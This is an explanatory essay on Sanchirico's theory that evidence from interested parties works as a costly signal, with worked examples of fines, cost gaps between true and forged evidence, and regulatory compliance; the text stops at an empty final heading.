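# Evidence as a costly signal: why proof works when lying costs more than telling the truth

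## Why evidence from an interested party needs explaining

Courts, regulators and licensing agencies often decide cases on evidence from the party whose conduct is in question. That party gains from a favourable decision and may lie to get one. The costly-signal theory of evidence, from the economic study of law, explains how such evidence can still influence conduct if producing it costs more for someone who misbehaved than for someone who did not. The main statement of the theory is *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* (2001), by the legal scholar Chris William Sanchirico.

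His examples come from everyday law. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that the drug works for its intended use. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act often require factories to sample their own emissions and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency. An inventor appealing the rejection of a patent application may file affidavits. In a civil suit over an accident, the defendant may testify that she took reasonable care, and in a criminal trial the accused may try to corroborate an alibi.

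In all of these cases, the law is meant to influence conduct that happens before any hearing, such as how the factory runs its filters or how the defendant drives. Sanchirico calls this conduct the primary activity. A hearing is any later occasion when someone presents evidence about that conduct, including a trial, an agency review or an approval decision. The burden of proof determines which party must produce evidence on an issue and loses if that evidence falls short. The drug company carries the burden before the FDA, so its drug stays off the market if its studies are inadequate. In a suit over an accident, the injured person normally carries it, although the defendant will usually want to offer evidence of her own.

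The state's reliance on the party's own account is puzzling. Filters cost money and careful driving takes time, so people would skip both if the law didn't require them. If declaring good conduct were enough to escape the penalty, the factory owner could skip the filters and make the declaration anyway. The state therefore has to deal with two temptations, to skimp on precautions and to lie about it at the hearing. Sanchirico complains that no earlier work had dealt with both.

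*Games, Information, and Evidence Production* (Sanchirico 2000) gives the example of a driver who says she took care. A court cannot accept her bare word, because she has an interest in what it concludes. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman 2025), a survey of the theoretical literature, traces the difficulty to what the speaker wants. A lawyer wants a ruling for her client whatever the client did, and a seller wants a sale whatever the quality of the goods. If someone would make the same request in every case, the request reveals nothing about which case it is. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Careful and careless drivers will both testify that they were careful, so the court learns nothing from the testimony.

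The threat of a perjury charge can keep people truthful if the added risk of punishment for lying outweighs what the lie would gain them. Sanchirico argues that this doesn't solve the puzzle, because somebody has to prove the perjury, presumably with evidence at another hearing, where the same puzzle arises. He adds that prosecutors are reluctant to bring such charges, especially in civil cases. One prosecutor, in a set of interviews that he cites, remarked that "if perjury were water, the people in civil court would be drowning." Sanchirico still accepts that a later perjury hearing could make lying at the first hearing more costly, and he includes this in the cost of false evidence.

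Officials rarely have only the party's own evidence to go on. Detectives investigate, regulators inspect, and opponents in a lawsuit find evidence against each other. Sanchirico deliberately sets these other sources aside to understand one common source of information before combining it with others.

### Spence's job market

Employers face a related problem because they cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring, and any applicant can claim to be productive. The economist Michael Spence worked out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can solve this problem with costly signals, which are actions that inform others because they cost more for people who lack the quality in question.

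Spence divides observable traits into indices, such as age or race, which the applicant can't control, and signals, which the applicant can change at a cost. His main example of a signal is education, whose cost includes time and mental strain as well as money. He argues that education can distinguish good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would weigh the same cost against the same wage offers and choose the same amount of schooling.

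His numerical example has two groups of workers. A worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2, and schooling changes neither figure. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain threshold of education belongs to Group II, so he pays 2 to applicants who reach the threshold and 1 to everybody else. Buying more than the threshold brings no extra pay, and neither does buying a little and stopping short of it. Each worker therefore chooses between no education and exactly the threshold amount. With a threshold of 1.5, the choice looks like this:

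| | Worth to the employer | Cost of reaching the threshold | Pay without education | Pay minus cost, with education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group II | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Group I workers stay out of school and Group II workers attend, so the employer's belief is correct and he has no reason to revise it. The same is true of every threshold between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.8, a Group I worker would keep 1.2 by going to school, more than the 1 she earns without it. Both groups would then go, and the employer could no longer use education to tell them apart. With a threshold of 2.4, even a Group II worker would keep only 0.8 by going to school, so nobody would go.

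Signalling of this kind can be wasteful. Suppose the two groups are equally large. If nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling at a threshold of 1.5, Group I workers earn 1 and Group II workers keep 1.25, so both groups are worse off, although the employer now knows whom he is hiring.

Sanchirico applies the idea to hearings with one change. In Spence's model an applicant has her talent before she enrols, but in Sanchirico's a driver chooses how carefully to drive, and that choice affects what her evidence will cost.

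### Evidence as data, trial as a detector

Scholars had written about legal evidence in formal terms well before Sanchirico, who sorts their work into Bayesian, moral hazard and omission approaches.

Bayesian writers assume that a court reasons about evidence as a scientist reasons about measurements. It starts with a prior belief about what happened and revises it by Bayes' rule, according to how often such evidence would appear under each possible version of events. Suppose that half of the drivers who come before a court were careful, and that eight in ten careful drivers can bring a supporting eyewitness, compared with two in ten careless drivers. Of a hundred drivers, forty careful ones and ten careless ones will then have a witness, so there is an 80 percent probability that a driver with a witness was careful.

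In Sanchirico's comparison, molecules under a microscope have no interest in what the scientist concludes and no means of influencing it, but a driver in court has both. Once a careless driver knows that a witness will clear her, she has reason to find one. If careless drivers also manage it eight times out of ten, the court will see forty careful and forty careless drivers with witnesses, and its estimate that such a driver was careful falls from 80 percent back to the 50 percent it started with. A Bayesian could reply that the court should use the frequencies that hold when drivers know what is at stake. That is right, but to find those frequencies the court has to work out what a false witness costs and what a careless driver would pay for one, and the pure Bayesian approach covers neither question.

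Sanchirico also objects that the Bayesian approach does not connect how courts weigh evidence with how people drive. He regards influencing conduct as arguably the main purpose of legal fact finding. A reader who thinks courts exist chiefly to judge the past correctly will give this objection less weight. The objection about hired witnesses holds either way, since false witnesses also make judgments about the past less accurate.

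In economics, moral hazard is the problem of getting someone to behave well when nobody can observe what they do. In the standard case, an employer cannot see how hard an employee works but can see how much she produces. Output is a noisy signal of effort, because hard work sometimes yields little and laziness sometimes yields a lot, but it is often good enough for the employer to tie pay to it. Gary Becker's 1968 model of law enforcement has the same structure, with detection in place of output. The prospect of punishment still deters when the state convicts some innocent people and acquits some guilty ones, as long as these errors are not too frequent. According to Sanchirico, Becker's model became the most popular model of trial in the economic literature on legal procedure.

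Suppose careful driving costs the driver $10, and a court holds careless drivers liable six times out of ten and careful drivers twice out of ten, for $50 each time. Her expected liability is $30 if she is careless and $10 if she is careful, so spending $10 on care saves her an expected $20 in court. Unlike the Bayesian approach, this calculation covers the primary activity, which here is driving, and Sanchirico calls it extremely useful as a model of procedure.

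Treating evidence as a detector cannot explain where the six in ten and the two in ten come from. An employee's output depends on her effort and on luck. A court's evidence depends on those too, but also on what the driver decides to show the court after the accident. If the careless driver can present the same case as the careful one, the court will hold her liable two times out of ten as well, and the $20 saving disappears. The detector is a fair description of a speed camera or a surprise inspection, where the driver or the factory has no say in the reading, but not of the cases Sanchirico begins with, in which the party supplies the evidence.

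Sanchirico notes that many models of litigation assume the court knows the facts, or reduce the trial to a fixed probability that it will find them. In others, the probability of error depends on how much effort the parties put into preparing for trial. He credits Daniel Rubinfeld and David Sappington with first suggesting, in 1987, that economists could see trial as signalling. But their model uses a fixed formula to turn the defendant's effort into the court's view of her guilt. It doesn't explain how she turns effort into evidence or why the court should believe that evidence.

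### Parties who withhold but do not lie

The omission approach deals directly with what a party chooses to show. It goes back to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which describes a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them, but he cannot misreport them. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can detect concealment and communication is free, the buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Milgrom meant the model to apply to regulators and courtrooms as well as to shops.

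Sanchirico explains the mechanism with a small example. The truth is a number between one and ten. The agent knows that it is three and wants the decision maker to think it is as high as possible. He may report a range, such as two to five, but the range must contain the true number, so he may not report five to eight. The decision maker announces in advance that she will act as if the truth were the lowest number in his range. The agent therefore sets the bottom of his range as high as the rule allows, which is three, and the decision maker learns the true number at no cost to her.

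The decision maker need not even announce the rule. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain why with an argument economists call unraveling. An agent with the highest number, ten, will prove it, because any other report would lead the decision maker to guess lower. She can therefore infer that a silent agent does not have a ten, so an agent with a nine gains by proving nine. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only the agent with a one has nothing to gain from speaking.

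In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between opposing parties brings out the truth. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want. When she is not, competition is generally not enough, although sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

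Unraveling requires every agent to be able to prove the truth, but honest people often have no proof. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model, first proposed by Ronald Dye in 1985, in which some agents can prove their number and others can prove nothing. Suppose that all numbers from one to ten are equally likely and that half of the agents at each number have no proof. The decision maker can no longer assume that a silent agent has the lowest number. Averaging over all the agents who would stay silent, she should estimate a silent agent's number at about 4.6. Agents who can prove a four or less therefore stay silent and are treated as a 4.6, as is an agent with a nine and no proof. Skepticism still leads agents to disclose good news they can prove, but it no longer reveals the whole truth, even though nobody lies.

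Sanchirico's objection is more basic, because he drops the rule against lying. In his version, the agent with the three can report whatever he likes. The decision maker again announces that she will act on the lowest number in the range he reports, and he reports exactly ten. Her rule discourages only vagueness, so it doesn't stop him from telling a precise lie. An agent with a one or a nine would also report ten, so the report carries no information, and a decision maker who realises this is left with her prior beliefs.

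Milgrom ruled out lies because the buyer may be able to verify a claim by watching a demonstration of the product, or because the law may require truth in advertising. The first reason is reasonable as long as the seller cannot rig the demonstration. The second has the same problem as relying on perjury law, since somebody has to prove at a hearing that the advertisement was false. Later economists modelled parties who search for evidence, stop when they please and show the court only some of it. Sanchirico points out that these models also rule out lies, because the parties may hide what they find but may not make anything up.

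Ben-Porath and colleagues define evidence as hard information, which establishes a fact whatever the incentives of the person presenting it. They illustrate this with the deed to a house. Someone who shows a deed with her name on it proves either that she has owned a house or that she has acquired a forged document. To decide which, a court has to ask how much trouble and money the forgery would have taken.

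## Sanchirico's model: evidence that costs less after good conduct

Sanchirico's model is based on the cost of forging evidence. In his main example, a regulator wants a firm to comply with a rule but cannot see whether it has. Compliance costs the firm $100,000. At the end of the period, the firm must appear before a review board, which decides on a fine using only the evidence the firm presents. One kind of evidence costs the firm $20,000 to produce if it has complied and $140,000 if it has not. Before the firm decides whether to comply, the regulator announces a $130,000 fine for failing to present this evidence.

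At the hearing, a firm that has complied can avoid the $130,000 fine by spending $20,000 on evidence, so it does. A firm that has not complied would have to spend $140,000 to avoid it, so it presents no evidence and pays the fine. The firm can foresee both outcomes when it decides whether to comply. Compliance costs $100,000 but cuts the cost of the hearing by $110,000, from $130,000 to $20,000, so the firm complies and comes out $10,000 ahead.

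In the example, a firm that skipped compliance is free to claim that it complied and to back up the claim with false evidence. It stays silent only because the false evidence would cost more than the fine.

The fine gives firms a reason to comply only if the evidence costs less for those that have complied. Suppose the regulator accepts evidence that always costs $50. Every firm would present it, so a firm would save nothing at the hearing by spending $100,000 on compliance. If the evidence always cost $1,000,000, no firm would present it. Every firm would pay the $130,000 fine, and again a firm would save nothing by complying. The evidence in the main example works because it is $120,000 cheaper for a firm that has complied.

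That difference is the cost gap, the extra cost of producing a piece of evidence when the claim it supports is false. Sanchirico calls evidence with such a gap endogenous cost evidence. Economists call something endogenous when it is determined inside a model, and here the party's earlier conduct determines what the evidence costs.

### How large the fine and the cost gap must be

Write *a* for the cost of compliance, *C* for the cost of the evidence after compliance, *N* for its cost without compliance, and *L* for the fine. At the hearing the firm pays for the evidence or pays the fine, whichever is cheaper. A firm that complied therefore pays the smaller of *L* and *C*, written min(*L*, *C*), and a firm that did not pays min(*L*, *N*). The firm complies if the saving at the hearing at least covers the cost of complying:

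min(*L*, *N*) − min(*L*, *C*) ≥ *a*

If the two sides are equal, the firm is indifferent, and Sanchirico follows the usual convention that it then does what the regulator wants.

Suppose that *N* is larger than *C*, as in the example. If the fine *L* is below *C*, firms pay it rather than produce the evidence, whether or not they complied, so compliance saves nothing at the hearing. If *L* is between *C* and *N*, a firm that complied presents evidence, while a firm that did not comply pays the fine. Compliance then saves *L* − *C*, so each extra dollar of fine adds a dollar to the saving. Once *L* exceeds *N*, a firm that did not comply also presents evidence, and the saving stays at *N* − *C* however high the fine goes.

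The cost gap is therefore the most the firm can save by complying, whatever the fine. A fine can make the firm comply only if *N* − *C* is at least *a*, and the smallest fine that works is *C* + *a*. In the example, the gap is $120,000, which exceeds the $100,000 compliance cost, and the smallest fine that works is also $120,000.

| Fine | Cost of the hearing after compliance | Cost of the hearing without compliance | Saving from compliance | Does the firm comply? |
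|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | No |
| $110,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 | No |
| $120,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | Just |
| $130,000 | $20,000 | $130,000 | $110,000 | Yes |
| $140,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 | Yes |

A fine of $110,000 fails because a firm that complies must also spend $20,000 to prove it, and the fine has to exceed the two costs combined. The same fine would be enough if the regulator could see what the firm did, since it is larger than the cost of compliance alone. Fines above $140,000 also work, although at $150,000, for example, a firm that had not complied would present the evidence too.

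Whether evidence can encourage good conduct depends on the dollar gap between its cost after good conduct and its cost after bad, not on the ratio. Sanchirico's companion article gives a smaller example in which careful driving costs $10. One piece of evidence costs a careful driver $2 and a careless one $14, and a fine of $13 makes care worthwhile. Another costs a careful driver 50 cents and a careless one $8. The ratio is higher for the second piece, at sixteen to one rather than seven to one, yet no fine will make care worthwhile with it, because the gap of $7.50 is less than the $10 cost of care.

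Suppose the cost of producing any evidence doubles, while care still costs $10. The second piece then costs a careful driver $1 and a careless one $16. This $15 gap exceeds the cost of care, so the court can induce care with a fine of $12. Before the increase, the court had to use the first piece, which cost a careful driver $2. Careful drivers therefore spend less on proof, even though all evidence costs more to produce.

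Sanchirico (1996), in *Enforcement by Hearing*, compares three pieces of evidence in the same way, for someone who can avoid injuring others by spending $25 on care:

| Evidence | Cost after care | Cost without care | Cost gap | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $100 | $125 |
| B | $50 | $76 | $26 | $75 |
| C | $25 | $49 | $24 | None |

Sanchirico sets the fine for B at exactly $75, so the person is just willing to take care. Evidence C is the cheapest for a careful person to produce, but its gap is $1 less than the cost of care.

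### Where the idea came from

*Enforcement by Hearing* is a draft of a working paper that Sanchirico first circulated in 1995 and later turned into his articles of 2000 and 2001. Its main predecessor is the signalling model of trial in Rubinfeld and Sappington's *Efficient Awards and Standards of Proof in Judicial Proceedings* (1987). They ask how a court can best adjust the standard of proof, and the penalty for failing to meet it, to limit the losses from convicting the innocent, acquitting the guilty, and defendants' spending on their defence.

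Sanchirico credits them with pointing to differences in the cost of evidence as an important mechanism. But their analysis begins at the trial, after the defendant has committed the crime or refrained from it. It does not cover how the prospect of a trial affects the decision to commit a crime, which is the main subject of his model.

He also cites a 1995 model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum in which a manufacturer chooses how much to spend on research and development. That spending affects the product's safety, which the price may then signal to consumers. As in Sanchirico's hearings, the sender has helped to determine her own type by an earlier choice that nobody else saw.

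Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can observe better than others. If the employer rewards only what he can see, the employee may neglect the rest, as when a teacher whose pay depends on test scores drills pupils in test-taking at the expense of creativity. In Sanchirico's model, evidence is the visible task and compliance is the hidden one, but rewarding evidence encourages compliance because complying makes the evidence cheaper to produce. Rewarding badly chosen evidence could make compliance less attractive. If a firm could prepare a better case by moving staff from its filters to its records office, for example, the evidence would cost more after compliance than without it.

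### The formal model

Sanchirico generalises the example to any number of actions and any range of evidence. The regulator and the firm are both risk neutral, so they care about average costs and not about how much the costs might vary.

The model has three phases. In the first, the regulator announces a liability schedule, which sets what the firm will pay for each body of evidence it might present. Sanchirico writes the schedule as *l*(*e*), where *e* is a whole case, with all its witnesses and documents. In the main example, the schedule has only two values, zero for the required evidence and $130,000 for anything else. The set of possible cases can be arbitrarily large, and it includes the bare statement "We were careful."

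In the second phase, the primary activity, the firm chooses an action *i*, such as a level of precaution. The actions run from the cheapest for the firm to the most expensive. Action *i* costs the firm *a*(*i*) and everybody else *h*(*i*), such as the expected harm to people living near a factory. Only the firm knows which action it chose.

In the third phase, the hearing, the firm chooses which case to present, much as a factory reports its own emissions under the Clean Air Act.

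Chance events can occur between the firm's action and the hearing. A machine may break down despite good maintenance, or someone may happen to be watching the factory from a nearby window. Sanchirico calls each set of circumstances a state, *s*, which has probability *p*(*s*). The firm learns the state before it chooses its evidence, but the regulator never learns it. The cost of presenting case *e* is *c*(*i*, *s*, *e*), so it can depend on what the firm did, the state, and the case itself. He allows for the firm's conduct having no effect on this cost because he wants to prove what follows if it has none.

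The firm chooses an action and a plan that specifies which case *e*(*s*) to present in each state. It chooses them to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

*a*(*i*) + Σ *p*(*s*) × [*l*(*e*(*s*)) + *c*(*i*, *s*, *e*(*s*))]

Σ means the sum over all states. A schedule "implements" action *i* if the firm's cheapest choice under that schedule includes *i*.

Chance makes it harder to induce compliance. In the main example, a flood might destroy the firm's records one time in ten. Evidence would then cost the firm $140,000 even if it had complied, rather than $20,000. With a $130,000 fine, the hearing costs a compliant firm $31,000 on average, since it spends $20,000 on evidence nine times in ten and pays the fine once. Compliance therefore saves $99,000 at the hearing, slightly less than it costs, so the firm does not comply. A fine of $135,000 raises the saving to $103,500 and restores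 compliance, but one compliant firm in ten then pays the fine because it lost its records. If floods come two times in ten, compliance can save at most 80 percent of $120,000, or $96,000, so no fine can induce it.

The regulator's aim is to make total cost to society as small as possible:

*a*(*i*) + *h*(*i*) + Σ *p*(*s*) × *c*(*i*, *s*, *e*(*s*))

The fine does not appear here because it only moves money from one party to another. The cost of evidence does, because the effort of preparing a case produces nothing else of value. In the example from *Enforcement by Hearing*, care costs $25 and reduces the expected harm to victims by $50, a net gain to society of $25. The cheapest evidence that can induce care is B, which costs the careful person $50. Since that exceeds the gain, Sanchirico concludes that enforcing care is not worthwhile, even though the court could do it.

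The schedule may include rewards as well as fines. Raising or lowering every payment by the same sum does not affect the firm's choices, which depend only on the differences between payments. A reward of $130,000 for presenting the evidence gives the firm the same reason to comply as a fine of $130,000 for not presenting it. Lost profits can also take the place of a fine, as when the FDA refuses to approve a drug that the company would have sold.

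### Why conduct does not change without a cost gap

Sanchirico's Proposition 1 shows that if, in every state, each piece of evidence costs the same whatever the firm did, no liability schedule can induce the firm to take any action except the one that is cheapest for it. This holds even for schedules with many grades of fine.

Suppose two firms are at the hearing in the same state, one that complied and one that did not. The evidence costs them the same and they face the same schedule, so they have the same options and the same best possible result. A firm can work this out before it decides whether to comply. Since compliance will not improve its position at the hearing, the firm considers only what compliance costs and chooses whatever is cheapest. The evidence therefore affects the firm's conduct no more than cheap talk would, even if it costs $1,000,000 to produce.

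A more general result in his appendix, Lemma 2, gives the size of the cost difference that the regulator needs. Action *i* can be implemented only if there is some plan of evidence for which the following holds against every alternative action *j*:

Σ *p*(*s*) × [*c*(*j*, *s*, *e*(*s*)) − *c*(*i*, *s*, *e*(*s*))] ≥ *a*(*i*) − *a*(*j*)

The left side is the average extra cost of producing the planned evidence after taking action *j* instead of action *i*. The right side is the extra cost to the firm of taking action *i* instead of *j*. With two actions and no chance events, the condition becomes *N* − *C* ≥ *a*.

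The proof uses an impostor, a firm that takes action *j* when the regulator wants action *i* and then presents, in every state, the same evidence it would have presented after action *i*. The fine depends only on the evidence, so the impostor pays the same fines as an obedient firm. It saves *a*(*i*) − *a*(*j*) on its conduct but spends more on its evidence. If the saving is larger than the extra spending, the impostor does better than the obedient firm under any schedule of fines, so no schedule can implement action *i*.

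Proposition 1 follows. If the firm's conduct doesn't affect the cost of evidence, the left side is zero for every plan. When *j* is the cheapest action, the right side is positive for any action that costs more, so the condition fails.

A cheating firm might profit more by presenting a weaker case and paying part of the fine than by copying an obedient firm's evidence. The condition is therefore necessary in general, but meeting it does not guarantee that some schedule will work. In the main example, a schedule with a fine of $120,000 does work.

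The condition must also hold against better conduct than the regulator wants. Sanchirico gives an example with three levels of care that cost the firm $0, $4 and $10. A piece of evidence costs $20 to produce after the lowest level, $10 after the middle one and nothing after the highest. Suppose the regulator wants the middle level, perhaps because the highest isn't worth its cost. This evidence cannot induce the middle level, because a firm that moves from there to the highest spends $6 more on care and saves $10 on evidence.

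A second piece of evidence costs $25, $20 and $15 at the three levels. If the fine is high enough that the firm always presents it, the firm's total costs are $25, $24 and $25, so it chooses the middle level. To get the firm to take less care, the regulator has had to switch to evidence that costs more at every level.

A regulator who could see the firm's conduct would not have this difficulty, since it could fine every level except the middle one. Sanchirico notes that an employer who pays by output would not have it either, since he can set any wage for any amount of output. An employer could therefore induce some conduct that a court cannot.

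### What the results depend on

The model assumes that the state commits in advance, that the party can pay, that both sides are risk neutral, and that everyone knows how conduct affects the cost of evidence. It also assumes that the state learns nothing about the conduct from anyone else.

Advance commitment matters because the hearing takes place after the firm has made its choice. In the main example every firm complies, and the regulator can work this out. Making each firm spend $20,000 to prove it then looks like a waste, so the regulator may be tempted to cancel the hearing. But a firm that expected the regulator to cancel would not comply. Sanchirico assumes that the regulator can bind itself to hold the hearing and collect the fine. He considers this realistic because statutes and precedents largely settle the rewards and punishments, and he notes that many models of law enforcement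 since Becker's have assumed the same.

This defence is more convincing for the size of a fine than for the weight given to a witness's testimony. A legislature can set a fine years in advance, but a jury decides whether to believe a witness after hearing her. Sanchirico avoids this problem by treating legislators, prosecutors, judges and juries as a single actor, and says their interaction is not his subject. The model still works with some unpredictability, because a risk-neutral firm responds to the average fine it expects for each body of evidence and needs only a fair idea of how juries usually react. But the schedule fails if juries regularly accept evidence that is easy to fake.

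The party must also be able to pay. In *Enforcement by Hearing*, Sanchirico assumes that the law can compel people to appear and can collect what they owe. Suppose the regulator can collect at most $110,000 from the firm in the main example. Compliance would then save the firm only $90,000 at the hearing, so it would not comply, even though the cost gap is large enough. When a firm has little money, it helps to find evidence that is very cheap to produce honestly. If the honest version cost $5,000, a fine of $105,000 would be enough.

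Risk neutrality makes no difference to the basic example, where every choice has a certain result, but it matters once chance is involved. In the version with the one-in-ten flood and the $135,000 fine, a firm that complies loses $120,000 nine times in ten and $235,000 the tenth time, an average of $131,500. A firm that does not comply loses $135,000 for certain. A risk-neutral firm complies because doing so saves $3,500 on average. A cautious firm might prefer the certain loss to a one-in-ten chance of losing $235,000, and so not comply.

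Proposition 1 holds only when the state relies on the party's own evidence. Sanchirico's companion article describes an observer who has no stake in the outcome and reports truthfully whether an accident has happened. If careful driving costs $10 and cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, a fine of $110 for each accident makes carelessness $11 more expensive on average, so the driver takes care. The court doesn't need any evidence from her, so the cost of her evidence doesn't matter. But using observers requires more people to come to court more often. In an ordinary lawsuit, the observer is also often the plaintiff, who gains if the court believes his report and so has a motive to lie.

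The most demanding assumption is that the regulator knows what evidence costs with and without compliance, which may seem as hard to observe as compliance itself. Sanchirico answers by distinguishing particular knowledge, of what a given firm did, from statistical knowledge, of how things generally work, such as how far compliance tends to reduce the cost of a certain kind of evidence. He argues that statistical knowledge is easier to get. A firm asked whether it complied has a strong reason to lie, because its answer will determine its own fine. It has less reason to lie about costs in its industry, because its answer is one data point among many and will be used in a system it may never encounter. Economists also assume this kind of statistical knowledge when they study optimal taxation and the relationship between employers and employees.

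The argument works best for an industry with many firms. If there are only three, each firm supplies a third of the data and can expect to face the resulting system. All three would benefit if the regulator chose evidence that was easy to fake, so they share a motive to exaggerate how hard that evidence is to fake. A firm that has never cheated may also not know what cheating would cost.

Firms also differ, and Sanchirico calls his assumption that they are identical a simplification. The regulator has to use one schedule for firms it cannot tell apart. In the main example, a firm whose compliance cost was $125,000 would not comply however large the fine, because the cost gap is only $120,000.

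A regulator who is unsure how large a fine to set can err on the high side, because any fine of $120,000 or more makes the firm in the main example comply. Overestimating the cost of false evidence is a more serious mistake. Suppose the regulator believes that the evidence costs $140,000 without compliance, but a new method of forgery has cut this to $90,000. The evidence now costs only $70,000 more without compliance than with it, and that difference is too small for any fine to work. If the fine is still $130,000, the firm skips compliance, spends $90,000 on forged evidence and saves $30,000. The review board would keep receiving the same evidence from every firm, although none had complied.

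## What makes false evidence more expensive, and when it is not

In Sanchirico's main example, the regulator can make the firm comply only because false evidence costs $120,000 more than true evidence, a figure he assumes. Whether his theory describes real hearings depends on what creates such a difference and how often there is none.

He accepts that any kind of evidence can be faked, and quotes the official notes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which state that "no class of evidence is free of the possibility of fabrication." Most evidence, he adds, consists of testimony, documents, recordings and the occasional object, and people can forge any of these at some cost.

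### Witnesses, experts and records

Suppose a driver brings three eyewitnesses who do not know one another, and all three confirm her account and hold to it when the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. People have no doubt staged such testimony before, but Sanchirico argues that a court has reason to believe it because staging it costs more than presenting true witnesses. True witnesses are whoever happened to be near the accident, and their stories agree because they all saw the same event. A driver who needs false witnesses has to find people willing to lie, coach them in the story and in how to appear sincere, and pay them for their time and risk.

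Cross-examination makes lying harder because witnesses don't know the questions in advance. If the lawyer asks where the bus was standing, honest witnesses can try to remember, but lying witnesses must have agreed on an answer beforehand, as they must for every other question the lawyer might ask. Honest witnesses misremember, so three true accounts won't match perfectly, but making three invented ones match takes far more work than remembering what happened.

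It is harder to explain what courts learn from expert witnesses, because the parties choose and pay them. The three experts on one side are not a random sample of their profession, and a party might find even a renowned expert willing to mislead. Sanchirico argues that the court can learn something from experts only because some opinions cost more to buy than others. If most engineers agree with the driver's account of the crash, she can hire any of them at the usual rate. If only two agree, she has to search for them, and they can charge more. An engineer who thinks the account is wrong will charge still more to testify against her own judgment.

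Expert testimony costs more when it contradicts the prevailing view in the profession, so the cost gap favors the truth only when that view is correct. When experts are evenly split, both sides pay the usual rate. When most experts are wrong, the party whose claim is true pays more.

*Dueling Experts*, a game-theoretic study, models partisan experts who routinely fabricate evidence. Each expert presents genuine evidence if it supports his side and invents some if it doesn't. The experts therefore always contradict each other, so a judge learns nothing from their disagreement alone. One of them always presents the genuine evidence available, but the judge sometimes mistakes it for a fabrication.

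Events often leave behind documents and recordings that nobody made for use in court. A factory that runs its filters will have invoices for replacement parts, higher electricity bills and emails from the maintenance crew. A factory that doesn't would have to forge all of these and make them consistent with one another and with the supplier's books. Sanchirico expects no technology to end the problem of forgery, because anyone who understands a new means of proof well enough to invent it can probably work out how to fake it. A court therefore has to compare the cost of forging a document with what the party stands to gain. It also has to ask how likely a genuine document would be to exist if the claim were true, since a factory that runs its filters should have invoices, but few careful drivers have film of their driving.

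How much more false evidence costs than true evidence also depends on the claim it supports. Sanchirico considers a plaintiff with a missing leg. Hardly anyone would cut off a leg to win a lawsuit, so the court can be sure that the injury is real. But a plaintiff who lost her leg through her own carelessness can show the same injury just as easily, so it is not evidence that the defendant was at fault.

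### The threat of a perjury charge

A false witness charges partly for the risk of prosecution. If he sees a one-in-twenty chance of a perjury conviction that would cost him $200,000, he will want an extra $10,000 to lie, which adds to the cost gap between false and true evidence. In Sanchirico's main example, part of the $140,000 that false evidence costs the firm could be its expected loss at a later hearing about its lies.

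The later hearing raises the same puzzle, because it is meant to influence whether the witness lies at the first. By Proposition 1, if his evidence at the second hearing costs the same whether or not he lied at the first, the prospect of that hearing gives him no reason to tell the truth. A third hearing, about lies told at the second, might supply the missing cost difference, but the same problem would then arise at the third. Sanchirico notes that in theory this regress is infinite. To end it, some hearing must have evidence that costs liars more for a reason other than the next hearing, such as the expense of coaching, or must rely on someone with no stake in the result.

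American courts in the 1990s relied little on later hearings to punish perjury. Sanchirico quotes the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who wrote in 1999 that judges often tell one another that a witness was obviously lying but very rarely refer the witness for prosecution. Posner thought that the courts had been designed, or had evolved, to withstand a good deal of perjury. Prosecutors told the researcher Harris that sorting truthful testimony from false was the jury's job.

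Perjury is by many accounts common, so Sanchirico doubts that prosecutions are rare because the threat of them works. He concludes that most of the sorting happens in the first hearing, through the costs of the evidence itself.

### Honest parties without records and practised forgers

Bad luck can make honest evidence expensive, as when a flood destroys a firm's records. Other parties have a more lasting problem because they never kept any evidence.

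Suppose a small firm complied with the rule but kept no records, and would now have to spend $90,000 to reconstruct the proof that costs a well-organised firm $20,000. A firm that expects a hearing can avoid this by keeping records. If they cost $5,000, it will spend $125,000 in total on compliance, records and evidence, which is less than the $130,000 fine, so the fine gives it reason both to comply and to keep records. The problem affects firms that complied out of habit or conscience and did not expect to need proof. Large companies with legal departments are less likely to make that mistake.

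A practised forger has the opposite advantage. It already has the templates, the staff and the compliant consultants, so false evidence might cost it only $30,000:

| Firm | Cost of evidence after compliance | Cost without compliance | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good records | $20,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 |
| No records | $90,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| Practised forger | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

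With a fine of $130,000, a practised forger that has not complied spends $30,000 to clear itself, while an honest firm without records spends $90,000.

Conduct, however, depends on the difference between what a firm would pay after complying and what the same firm would pay after not complying. All three firms still save something at the hearing by complying, but only the first saves more than the $100,000 that compliance costs. The reversal between firms matters to a board that wants to tell from the evidence who complied, while the small gaps in the last two rows matter to a board that wants more firms to comply.

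Wealth also matters, because a rich party can more easily find the money for a false witness even though the price is no lower. A careful driver who has $3,000 and needs a $15,000 reconstruction of the accident will lose as surely as if the evidence did not exist. Her careless but wealthy opponent can pay for experts to contradict her.

Practice makes forgery cheaper partly because a forger can reuse the work. Suppose a firm spends $120,000 to design a set of false records and $5,000 to adapt them for each hearing. The forgery costs $125,000 if the firm uses it once, but $8,000 per hearing if it uses it forty times. A regulator that repeatedly demands the same evidence from the same firm can therefore expect the cost gap to shrink.

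### When skill at gaming blurs the signal

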